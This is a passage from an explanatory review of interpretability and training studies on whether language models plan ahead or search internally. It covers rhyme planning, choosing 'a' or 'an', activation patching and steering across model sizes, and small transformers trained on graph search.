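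The researchers gave the model the first line "The soldier marched into the night". The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The researchers then measured how strongly the activations pointed toward "fight" and toward "light", swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. This time the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light".

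This is causal evidence of both forward and backward planning. The researchers made the exchange at every token, so the result is less specific about where the planning happens than the Haiku experiment, which traced the effect to the line break. It also doesn't show that the model had considered "light" as an alternative, because the exchange would strengthen "light" even if the model had barely represented it before.

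A broader experiment suggests that Sonnet 4.5 relies on these directions when it writes verse. At each token, the researchers removed the ten most active directions, except those for words the model was already likely to write next. Sonnet 4.5's score for writing sonnets fell well below that of Haiku 4.5, the paper's smaller comparison model. Performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely changed, but translation and summarization also got worse, so the drop in the sonnet score can't be attributed to the loss of planned rhymes alone.

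### Whether several candidates amount to search

Of the evidence so far, the rhyme experiment comes closest to showing search. In the two-hop studies, a model needed only one bridge entity. Here, Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for at least two possible endings active at once, and the ending it used affected how it wrote the line.

A search would also have to score the candidates against an objective. Two results from Lindsey and colleagues fit this. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "habit" instead, and when they activated a different rhyme sound, the probabilities of the final words changed.

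Simple association predicts the same results. Suppose that the sound of "it" adds 2 units of activation to both words, and that "carrot" adds 1 more to "rabbit" because the two often occur together, so "rabbit" leads 3 to 2. Suppressing "rabbit" leaves "habit" with the most activation, and changing the sound removes most of the activation for both. In this account, the model picks the word with the most activation, but no separate step evaluates how well each word would work in the poem. An image classifier, which generally doesn't count as an optimizer, chooses its label in much the same way.

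The 2019 definition is loose enough that this could count as a very small search. The features for the rhyme sound represent a condition the ending should satisfy, and the activations of "rabbit" and "habit" could serve as the candidates' scores. But in the graph, the rhyme features activate the candidates, and a search would also need to use the rhyme, or some other aim, to reject a candidate. Both of the named candidates rhyme, and neither the graph nor the interventions show the model rejecting a word because it doesn't rhyme.

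The injected words provide some evidence against such a check. After a first line ending in "light", the model originally ended the second line with "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. If the model checked its planned word against the rhyme before writing the line, it should have rejected "green". The evidence isn't decisive, because the injection may have been strong enough to override a check, or may have come after the point in the network where a check would happen.

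A model may have several words active at once without weighing them as options. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 long lists of words and used the lens to see which words it represented. After the single word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". After eight animals, it was full of animal names, including some that had yet to appear in the list. The researchers concluded that the model was representing the category "animal" through the words that belong to it. "Rabbit" and "habit" might likewise be part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a rhyme sound, though the two findings come from different models and methods.

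A model can also settle on one of two alternatives without comparing their merits. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a numerical blend of two countries. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they were usually close to those for one country or the other, even when the blend was ambiguous. Neither choice offered any advantage. If planned words compete in a similar way, the word with the strongest associations could be selected without any evaluation.

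In their discussion, Lindsey and colleagues make the stronger claim that models use representations of goals to "select for goal-maximizing behavior". Their experiments show that a goal word influences the line, but not that the model chose the word because it would give the best line. To test this, researchers could keep "rabbit" and "habit" equally active and add a requirement that favors one of them, such as a ban on animals. If the model represented the new requirement and their ranking changed because of it, that would be much better evidence of search. Association could still explain the result if the ban suppressed all animal words, so the researchers would also have to find the step that compares the candidates with the requirement.

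### What the graphs could hide

The graph shows no scoring step, but this is weak evidence that the model has none. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does. They chose to present cases that worked, and they simplified the graphs by grouping related features by hand. They describe the results as existence proofs, meaning the mechanisms occur in these examples but may not be common.

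The model could easily be comparing candidate rhymes in its attention heads. The graph would not show this because it treats the heads as fixed, which is a known problem with the method. In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the researchers found that features for "antonym" influenced the answer partly by changing which tokens the heads read from, and the graph couldn't show that interaction.

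The transcoder can also make a computation look simpler than it is. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful...* describes a test on a small logical network built so that its workings were known. A cross-layer transcoder could reproduce the network's behavior while replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. Training can encourage this because it rewards using few active features, and a direct connection may need fewer than a chain. The post gives only preliminary evidence that the same thing happens in language models. This error could hide a process that first proposed rhymes and then rated them, because the graph might show only direct connections from the sound to the chosen word.

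These problems affect the evidence for planning much less. The researchers changed features in the original model and observed the words it wrote, so the result doesn't depend on the graph being complete. Measured effects on other features are less reliable, because the procedure holds the earlier layers at chosen values, which partly guarantees agreement with the graph there. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions of the general method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

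### No comparison of sizes

A study of one model can't show that planning depends on size. Anthropic hasn't published the number of parameters in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Lindsey and colleagues didn't run the rhyme experiment on a smaller model. They compared it with a smaller model only on how much each used the same features for different languages. They list how scale affects planning as an open question, including whether planning appears gradually or suddenly.

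The soldier couplet doesn't show whether model size affects rhyme planning. Sonnet 4.5 may well be larger than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it is also newer and trained differently, and the researchers studied it with a different tool. Gurnee and colleagues compared three models on two-hop questions, where swapping the bridge entity changed the answer in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. But that result is about recalling facts, and they say they don't know how the representations behind it change with model size. To find an effect of size on rhyme planning, researchers would need to run the same test on small and large models of one family.

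## Planning ahead in models of increasing size

Developers of open models often release the same design in several sizes, so researchers can run the same planning test on all of them. It is harder to decide what counts as planning. At every token, a language model computes activations that its attention heads can read at later tokens, and these often contain information about words the model hasn't written yet. But ordinary pretraining rewards the model only for predicting each next token, so it isn't obvious why it would compute anything to help predict a word ten tokens away.

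In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) considered two explanations for why a model computes information that helps it predict later tokens. Under the pre-caching explanation, the model computes something because it will help with a later token, even though it doesn't help with the next one. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, whatever helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones. For example, partway through a detective story, a representation of the genre helps the model predict the next word and is just as useful fifty words later.

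### Training that ignores later tokens

In ordinary training, an error at one token changes how the model computes at that token and at every earlier token that the prediction drew on. Let ℓⱼ be the error at token j, and let θᵢ be the model's parameters as it uses them at token i. The gradient that training follows is the sum of

∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ over all pairs with i ≤ j

Only the terms with i < j reward the model for computing something now that it will use later. Wu and colleagues removed those terms and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training has not adapted them for later use. The myopia gap, which is the myopic model's error minus the ordinary model's, measures how much pre-caching helps.

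They first checked that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all. In an artificial task, a two-layer network received a series of random numbers and usually had to repeat the current one. Occasionally it had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Ten sines are hard to compute at once, so it helps to compute each one when its number arrives. The ordinary network learned to do this even when the sum came up only 1% of the time, so about 90% of the sines it computed were never needed. Its error was below 0.1 in every version of the task. The myopic network's error was between 0.97 and 1.26, where always outputting zero would give an error of 1.26.

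The gap between ordinary and myopic training was much smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on short passages, and the loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that couldn't read any earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text without having learned to prepare anything for later tokens, so breadcrumbs explain nearly all of that benefit at this size.

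Wu and colleagues also tested eight models from Pythia, a family of open models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with size, starting with the 70-million model, and they concluded that pre-caching matters more in larger models. The evidence is weaker than for GPT-2 because they started with finished models, which had presumably already learned to pre-cache, and trained them further on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens instead of training from scratch. Part of the gap may reflect how much each model had to unlearn in a short time, and larger models may have had more to unlearn.

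Pre-caching overlaps only partly with planning. A model can store the sine of a number for later without having a goal. Conversely, a model that represents "accountant" in time to write "an" uses that representation for the next token, so a myopic model could learn to do this too. The growing gap shows that larger models prepare more information in advance, but not that they choose a later word and write toward it.

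### "A" or "an" before a word not yet written

Hanna and Ameisen looked for representations of a word that comes later than the next token, whether or not those representations also help with the next token. To count as latent planning, a representation must meet the two conditions described earlier. It must cause the model to write the later word (forward planning) and shape the words leading up to that word (backward planning).

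Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and added the 32-billion model in tests that needed only its output. Their main task used descriptions of 458 professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Of the nouns described, 353 take "a" and 105 take "an". A model that always writes "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they reported recall for each article separately. Recall for "an" is the share of cases needing "an" in which the model writes it.

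Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The two smallest models had zero recall for "an" because they always wrote "a". Recall for "an" rose smoothly through the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, and among the five main models only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.8.

The smaller models often failed even though they could produce the noun. Given the correct article, even the smallest models produced the expected noun fairly often. This was clearer in a second task, where the models had to say how many animals remained after some had left, and so had to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. Given the right verb, every model gave the right number. Without it, small models produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction in time to write the number, but they didn't use the result one word earlier to choose the verb.

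Hanna and Ameisen built attribution graphs like those for Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out how the 14-billion-parameter model succeeds, using a separate transcoder for each layer. At the word "is", the graphs contained features for "accountant", which activated further features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero in cases a model had got right made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases it had got wrong made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models tend to write anyway. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

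A feature for "accountant" might also promote "an" directly, because the two often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding the other features fixed, and the effect became much weaker. Most of the influence therefore passes through an intermediate step, in which the planned noun activates a feature for the article it needs. They also considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, which would require no planning. They think this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where they found the same kind of mechanism.

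Boosting the planning features also worked in the 4-billion and 8-billion models, so these models have at least part of the mechanism. Many planning features were active when they correctly wrote "an", and far fewer when they failed. The 14-billion model had many active in both cases, and the two smallest models rarely had any. At least part of the improvement with size seems to be that the model retrieves the noun more reliably before it writes the article.

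The size at which planning appears depends on the task and on training, so two models with the same number of parameters and layers can differ in what they plan. The 8-billion-parameter model always wrote "is" when it should have but was unreliable with "an". In Spanish, where the models had to choose "el" or "la" before a noun, no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features. The base versions, which lack instruction training, were slightly better at "an" from 1.7 billion parameters up but never became reliable at "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article task resembles pretraining text, while instruction training puts more weight on arithmetic.

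### Rhymes that steering can change

Rhyming tests planning over most of a line, whereas the word "an" comes directly before the planned noun. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines of couplets, written by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model so that the other models couldn't have memorized them, and had each model write the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if words that share only a vowel sound count as rhymes.

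The attribution graphs suggest that the larger models usually begin the second line with little preparation for the rhyme and choose it near the end. There, features that detect the approaching line break cause attention heads to read the rhyme sound from the end of the first line, and the model then picks a word with that sound. When the researchers boosted these features too soon, the models rhymed more than two words early and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

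Hanna and Ameisen then tried to change the rhyme by steering, or altering the model's activations to influence its output. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and boosted those for a different one. The 14-billion-parameter model ended its second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without steering, it produced the original rhyme about 60% of the time. This counts as forward planning because activations at the end of the first line cause the rhyme at the end of the second.

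Steering also changed words in the middle of the line, and in the 8-billion and 14-billion models it changed them more than random sampling did. These changes could reflect backward planning or could have nothing to do with the new rhyme, so the researchers added a control. Suppose the original second line is "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", and steering toward the sound of "light" turns it into "Hope flickers softly in the night". The researchers delete the last word of both versions and have the model complete each one while still steering it toward the new sound. If the model chose "softly in the" to prepare for "night", "Hope flickers softly in the" should lead to the new rhyme more often than "Hope flickers where the shadows" does.

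With steering on, the models reached the new rhyme about equally often from the beginnings they had written under steering and from the original beginnings. With steering off, they returned to the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time, even from the beginnings written under steering. They reached the old rhyme from the original beginnings almost every time, but the researchers had selected couplets that already rhymed, which exaggerates the difference.

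The control rules out strong backward planning toward a rhyme sound, but it might miss a weak form. Dozens of words rhyme with "light", and the first half of a line rarely excludes all of them, so a model that prepared the line only slightly would gain little in this test. The results for the two largest models did lean in the direction expected from planning.

Hanna and Ameisen found something closer to backward planning over a few words. In a minority of couplets, a feature for one specific word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote "in the night". They boosted such features while the models continued fragments of simple children's stories. One continuation changed from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Larger models more often adapted the preceding words in this way, but even the 14-billion-parameter model produced the word in a coherent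 and suitably adapted sentence only about 10% of the time.

### A rhyme stored at the line break

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for the planned rhyme were active at the line break. Ma and Rui probed the same position in 14 open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The coming rhyme was easier to decode there in larger models, but only Gemma-3-27B used it. They also compared a probe at the line break with one at the first word after it. Higher accuracy at the line break means the rhyme information is concentrated there rather than building up over the line.

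In Gemma-3, this difference rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was clearly above zero only in the largest models, which have 32 billion and 70 billion parameters respectively. But on ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess from word frequencies, so these models don't carry this information everywhere.

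For the patching test, Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations in every layer from one line's run into the other's, either at the rhyme word or at the line break. The table shows how often the second line then switched to the other rhyme.

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
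| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3, the rhyme information that probes detected at the line break increased steadily with model size, but patching showed that this information had no effect on the output at 12 billion parameters and a large effect at 27 billion.

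Patching Gemma-3-27B's 62 layers one at a time shows that, in the early layers, the rhyme depends on the activation at the rhyme word. Around layer 30, that effect drops sharply and the rhyme starts to depend on the activation at the line break, where the effect of patching peaks at 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff, and they traced it to a few attention heads. They ranked the heads by how strongly they read from the rhyme word at the line break. Patching only the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect, but patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of cases.

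Those five heads could have been carrying other information about the altered line, so Ma and Rui ran a stricter test. They changed only the activation at the rhyme word, recorded what the five heads passed to the line break, and inserted only that into a normal run. This changed the rhyme 57% of the time, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

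These rates come from only five pairs of first lines, with 20 samples for each. At the best layer, the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% average is 48% to 78%. The difference between the models is more certain than the exact rates. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison by steering between ten rhyme sounds, which takes much more data, and again only Gemma-3-27B responded at the line break.

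The handoff is evidence only of forward planning, because Ma and Rui scored the last word of the line but not the words leading up to it. The handoff also doesn't show that Gemma plans more than Llama. A model can copy the rhyme sound to the line break and leave it there until it needs a rhyme, which would be pre-caching without preparing the words that lead up to the rhyme.

Outside poetry too, information can be readable from a model's activations without the model using it. In 2025, Dong and colleagues trained probes to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story, and treated accurate predictions as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated this and obtained similarly good predictions from Llama-3 8B and some Qwen-3 models. They then replaced the activations at the prompt's last token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different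 animal. In each model, the story switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

### Planning at one billion parameters

*What's the plan?* tests 23 models and reaches a very different conclusion, calling implicit planning a "universal mechanism" present in models from 1 billion parameters up. The disagreement is mostly about which test a model has to pass to count as planning.

| Study | What the model has to do | Smallest model that does it |
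|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Write "an" in over 80% of the cases that need it | Qwen-3 14B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Always write "is" when the answer is 1 | Qwen-3 8B |
| Ma and Rui | Switch rhymes when the line-break activation changes | Gemma-3 27B |
| *What's the plan?* | Switch rhymes under steering at the end of the first line | 1-billion models |
| *What's the plan?* | Write second lines that favor the rhyme more than chance | 1-billion models |

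For the steering test, the researchers generated 1,050 first lines with ten rhyme sounds. To steer from one sound to another, they averaged the activations for first lines with each sound and added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

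The two studies largely agree on where the rhyme information is located. Ma and Rui also changed the rhyme in two 1-billion-parameter models by patching the rhyme word, but they describe this as the model conditioning on that word and don't count it as a plan. Their reading seems better, because a model must get the sound from the first line to rhyme at all, so changing that information should change the rhyme even if the model doesn't use it until the last moment. Changing the rhyme by patching the rhyme word therefore shows little more than that the model can rhyme.

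*What's the plan?* also complicates the account of Gemma. Intervening at the line break changes the rhyme in Gemma2 9B, but Ma and Rui found no such effect in the larger Gemma-3 12B, so size alone doesn't determine where a model stores the rhyme. Although intervening at the line break can also change Gemma3 27B's rhyme, the model could still rhyme when the researchers prevented it from reading either the line break or the rhyme word during the second line. It couldn't when they blocked both.

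The disagreement is about backward planning. *What's the plan?* tests for it by taking the second line of a couplet a model has written, removing the last word and the whole first line, and asking the model to finish what remains. In one example, the first line ended in "brick", and the model sees only "And stood for years, enduring every". If it often adds "trick" or another word with that sound, the paper concludes that the line was leading toward the rhyme. All the models did this more often than chance, and lines written while a model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

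This test is easier to pass than Hanna and Ameisen's. It compares a line with lines written for other rhyme sounds, while they compared two beginnings for the same couplet. If a first line ends in "night", both it and the next line are likely to be about darkness. The second line may then end in "light" because of its subject, even if the model never prepared for the rhyme. The steering might also bring in some of the subject matter, since the researchers computed it from whole lines that end in such words. A model could also pass by preparing only the last two or three words, which is the kind of local planning that Hanna and Ameisen found.

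Results also differ between the studies for the articles "a" and "an". In *What's the plan?*, the models answered questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" or "heart". Steering the models from one noun toward the other shifted the choice between "an" and "a" in all 23 models, including the smallest. Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models never wrote "an". But a shift in how often a model writes "an" is a lower standard than writing it in most of the cases that need it. The questions in *What's the plan?* were also easier, because the researchers kept only those that at least two of three small models answered correctly, and every prompt included an example answer with "an".

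Another problem is that the steering may include information about the article as well as the noun, because the researchers computed it from questions that lead to "an eye" and questions that lead to "a heart". It could then change the article even if the model had not planned the noun. They partly address this with a question about lost keys, to which Gemma3 27B normally answers that there "are 3" left. Under steering, it wrote "is" in 93% of cases and gave the answer 1 in 58%. When the researchers supplied "is" without steering, the model never answered 1, so the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb. This is reasonable evidence of a planned answer, but only in the largest Gemma model.

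The same study found that size matters for planning a specific word. The researchers steered the ending of one couplet between "light" and "night", which rhyme, so changing the rhyme sound wouldn't be enough. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. This suggests that small models represent only the sound they need, while larger ones start to represent the word itself, but the researchers tested few prompts and the two models come from different generations.

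Most of the evidence from small models concerns only the rhyme sound, which "light" and "night" share, so it can't show that a model searched between the two words. In the larger models, steering changed the influence of a specific word, but it provided no evidence that the model had compared the two.

### One kind of planning at a time

Hanna and Ameisen explain the mixed results by how hard planning is for a model to learn and how much it reduces the training loss. Backward planning is hard to learn because a model has to retrieve a later word early and learn how to prepare for it in that particular context. They suggest that a model learns to do this only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce the loss, and that it would then learn the most useful cases first. Errors with "an" can occur in almost any English text, while rhyming couplets are rare, so a model may learn to plan when choosing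 the article but never learn to plan a line of verse. A larger model has the capacity to learn more of these cases.

This hypothesis is about training, but Hanna and Ameisen examined only finished models. The pattern across tasks still supports it. If models acquired one general ability to plan, they should start to pass all the tests at about the same size. In the Qwen-3 family, however, reliable agreement appeared at 8 billion parameters for "is" and at 14 billion for "an", while strong backward planning in verse had not appeared at all. *What's the plan?* also reports that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. A direct test would be to train a model of the same size with many more couplets in its training data and check whether backward planning in verse appears.

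If the explanation is right, size does affect planning, but not in the way Hubinger and colleagues expected. As they get larger, the Qwen-3 models seem to gain separate rules, each linking a later word to the words it needs before it, rather than one search procedure that could serve many tasks. In terms of the 2019 toy model, this is closer to tuning by the base optimizer than to search at run time.

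Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs would put more pressure on it to plan than ordinary pretraining does. Pretraining always supplies the correct earlier words, so a model that fails to predict "an" is still given it before predicting "accountant". When a model trains on its own outputs, it has to continue from its mistakes. In *What's the plan?*, instruction-tuned models generally had higher planning scores for rhymes than base models of the same size. This fits the suggestion, but the instruction-tuned models were also better at rhyming, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of instruction tuning.

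## Small transformers trained on tasks that need search

Search may rarely help a model predict ordinary text, so a language model that doesn't search might still be able to learn how. To test whether transformers can learn to search, researchers train small ones from scratch on puzzles that seem to require it. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) uses graphs made of nodes connected by one-way edges. The input lists the edges in random order and names a start node and a goal node. The model has to output the next node on a route from the start to the goal.

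Finding a simple proof has the same structure. Suppose that mammals are warm-blooded and have fur, that warm-blooded animals can shiver, and that animals with fur shed. To prove that a mammal called Alice can shiver, the right first step is to infer that she is warm-blooded. She also has fur, but that leads only to the conclusion that she sheds.

### Graphs without shortcuts

Saparov and colleagues measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps a model must search from the start to tell the right branch from the others. In randomly generated graphs, the lookahead is usually one or two. A transformer trained on such graphs did badly on larger lookaheads, even those that occasionally appeared in its training data.

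The researchers therefore designed graphs that make shortcuts useless. Each graph begins with a chain of edges from the start to the goal, and all chain lengths are equally common. Other branches leave the start and run at least as far as the goal, so the model can't rule them out early. Another chain leads into the start, and extra nodes connect to the rest at random. Without these additions, the model could exploit regularities in how many edges enter each node.

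A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million examples of this kind, with up to 41 nodes each, solved nearly every new graph of every type. Its advantage over an ordinary language model was that each token could attend to the tokens after it as well as those before it. A second model, trained only on lookaheads of up to 12, also worked on lookaheads of 13 and 14 but not on longer ones.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

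To find out how the trained models solved the task, the researchers changed individual attention weights and noted which changes affected the answer. They then altered parts of the input to see what information each important weight depended on. This gave them a map of the computation for each of 2,000 graphs. Almost all the maps from trained models contained the same procedure, which didn't appear in an untrained network.

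In this procedure, the activations for each node hold a set of other nodes, either those it can reach or those that can reach it. At each layer, all the nodes simultaneously look up another node at the edge of their own set and add that node's set to it.

One example graph has two branches, A→B→C→D→E and A→P→Q→R→S. The start is A and the goal is E, so the model has to answer B, not P. The table shows an idealized version in which each node's set contains that node and the nodes that lead to it.

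| After layer | Set at C | Set at D | Set at E | Set at S | Furthest reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C | C, D | D, E | R, S | 1 edge |
| 2 | A, B, C | B, C, D | C, D, E | Q, R, S | 2 edges |
| 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D, E | A, P, Q, R, S | 4 edges |

At layer 2, E looks up D and gains C. At layer 3, E looks up C, whose set already extends back to A, and gains A and B. The set at E now contains B but not P, which determines the answer. On a longer chain, a fourth layer would reach 8 edges and a fifth 16, so n layers reach 2ⁿ⁻¹ edges.

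Yao and colleagues' networks needed about one layer per hop because they followed a chain of memorized facts in order. In this task, every edge is in the prompt, so the model can join distant parts of a route before determining whether they are relevant. The network's depth still limits the length of the routes it can find.

By the same formula, six layers could reach 32 edges, while the longest lookahead that fit in the input was 20. The trained models had more layers than they needed and often merged smaller sets than they could have. Saparov and colleagues think the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed on much longer ones because it had learned the merging operation, but not to use it as fully as those graphs required.

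### Larger graphs and larger models

The researchers trained eight-layer models of a fixed size on graphs with different maximum numbers of nodes, using 14 random starting points for each maximum and 236 million examples per run. As the maximum increased, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero.

They then fixed the maximum at 31 nodes and varied model size, mainly by making the model wider. Larger models reached an early plateau sooner, but model size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to get past the plateau and solve the task. The result was similar for models that, like ordinary language models, read only earlier tokens.

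Saparov and colleagues concluded that increasing scale will not lead to robust search, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. A small model can already represent a procedure that works on 31-node graphs, so extra width adds little that the task requires. The difficulty is getting from random parameters to that procedure, a problem Hubinger and colleagues called reachability. The experiment doesn't show what a much larger network would do on much larger graphs, and the researchers leave open the possibility that search would emerge there.

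Writing out the search did not remove the problem. In one version, the model saw the list of nodes visited so far and had to choose the next one in a depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end before backing up to try another. Three layers were enough for this at every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger models learned from fewer examples, but they used so much more computation per example that smaller models needed less computation in total to train.

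### A search that compares no scores

Computer scientists would call the merging procedure a search because it explores a graph until it connects the start with the goal. It is less clear whether the procedure meets the 2019 definition. The possible outputs are the neighbors of the start, and the objective is to reach the goal. One could say that B scores 1 because it leads to E and that P scores 0. Hubinger and colleagues don't require a score to have more than two values.

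But most of the computation does not involve this objective. The network builds sets for all the nodes, including S, which doesn't affect the answer. If the goal changed from E to S, the network would build the same sets, and only the last lookup would differ. This is closer to filling in a table of connections and reading one entry than to proposing options and evaluating them.

The training also didn't favor any successful route over another. When a graph had several routes to the goal, the researchers picked one at random as the correct answer for training and accepted any of them in testing. A better test of the definition would give each edge a weight and ask for the route with the lowest total weight. The network would then have to represent the total weights of different routes and compare them.

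### A shortcut under teacher forcing

Ordinary training always gives a language model the correct earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argued that this can stop a model from learning to plan. In their path-star task, several arms of equal length lead out from the start, with the goal at the end of one arm, and the model has to write the whole route to the goal.

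The two-branch graph above is a small example, with the answer A, B, C, D, E. When the model predicts C during training, B is already in its input, so it only needs to find the edge that leaves B. It can predict D and E the same way. Only B requires the model to work out which branch leads to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan called the shortcut for C, D and E the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

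The model could have learned to trace the arm back from the goal by training on the later nodes. Once the shortcut predicts those nodes correctly, they no longer provide a training signal for tracing, and the model has to learn the whole procedure from its errors on the first node alone. If tracing takes l steps and each step has c possible operations, training has to find the right combination among cˡ. With 10 possible operations and 5 steps, there are 100,000 combinations, and one with even a single wrong step does no better than a guess. Under assumptions of this kind, Bachmann and Nagarajan proved that the time needed to learn the task grows exponentially with the number of steps.

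Their experiments fitted this account. They trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture. All three fit up to 200,000 training examples, but on new graphs with d arms they found the right route only about 1/d of the time, as if they had picked an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even when it didn't lead to the goal.

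The same models learned the task easily when they had to write the route backward from the goal, where every step is a single lookup. The researchers also tried "teacherless" training, which replaces the earlier nodes of the answer with placeholders to make the shortcut impossible. Most models then failed to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned the task and solved new examples. These models learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that they were learning to trace the arm backward.

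### Easier versions of the same problem

The shortcut is probably not the whole explanation, because Saparov and colleagues' models succeeded even though they also had to learn from a single correct node per graph. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, attributed the difference to variety in the training graphs. A model that learns to solve graphs with a lookahead of one has learned part of what it needs for a lookahead of two, and so on. In the original path-star experiments, every graph in a run had the same number of arms and the same length, so the model never saw an easier version.

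Frydenlund tested this with small transformers that read only earlier tokens, as language models do. He confirmed that they couldn't learn the original task even on graphs of nine nodes. Several modest changes made it learnable on small graphs:

- hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes in the answer during training;
- naming a random node on the correct arm as the target, instead of always the last one;
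- mixing graphs of different lengths;
- training on certain branching trees and then testing on path-star graphs.

The second and third of these changes leave the shortcut available. According to Frydenlund, all four give the model smaller problems whose solutions form part of the full solution. Yao and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they taught short chains of facts before long ones.

A failed experiment suggests that models may fail to plan in this task because they haven't learned to follow a chain of edges internally, rather than because choosing between arms is hard. Frydenlund had models first write out, for every arm, the node next to the start and the node at the arm's end as a pair. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could often identify the correct node at one end but couldn't find its partner, although this only requires following edges and involves no choice.

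Bachmann and Nagarajan had conjectured that teacher forcing would cause the same failure in richer tasks such as writing stories. Frydenlund's results weaken that argument, since ordinary text contains problems of many sizes and his changes mostly kept standard training. But his methods all stopped working as he made the arms longer or added more of them. He also warned against using graph search as a stand-in for search in general. The nodes in these graphs are arbitrary symbols, while words have meanings that might help a model identify which things belong together.

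### Looking ahead before writing

Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, changed the model's computation as well as its training. In their method, latent lookahead, the model runs several extra times before it writes a token. After each run, it adds its final activations to the input as a latent position, in place of a written token. The model is trained to predict a different upcoming token of the answer at each latent position. These positions can attend to one another in both directions, so the prediction for a later token can change the prediction for the first. The model then writes the token predicted at the first latent position.

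Sudoku shows why this might help. Suppose the first empty cell could hold 1 or 3, but a later cell in the same row can hold only 3. Someone who fills the cells from left to right has to check the later cell before they can tell that the first one must be 1.

The researchers trained two-layer transformers on four kinds of puzzle. ProsQA asks which of two nodes in a graph a given node can reach. The "pause" models had the same number of extra positions, but these contained only a meaningless token.

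| Puzzle | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Maze | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The method substantially improved results on 9×9 Sudoku, solving 142 of 400 test puzzles instead of about 50. On the mazes, it solved only about six more out of 200, which could easily be chance.

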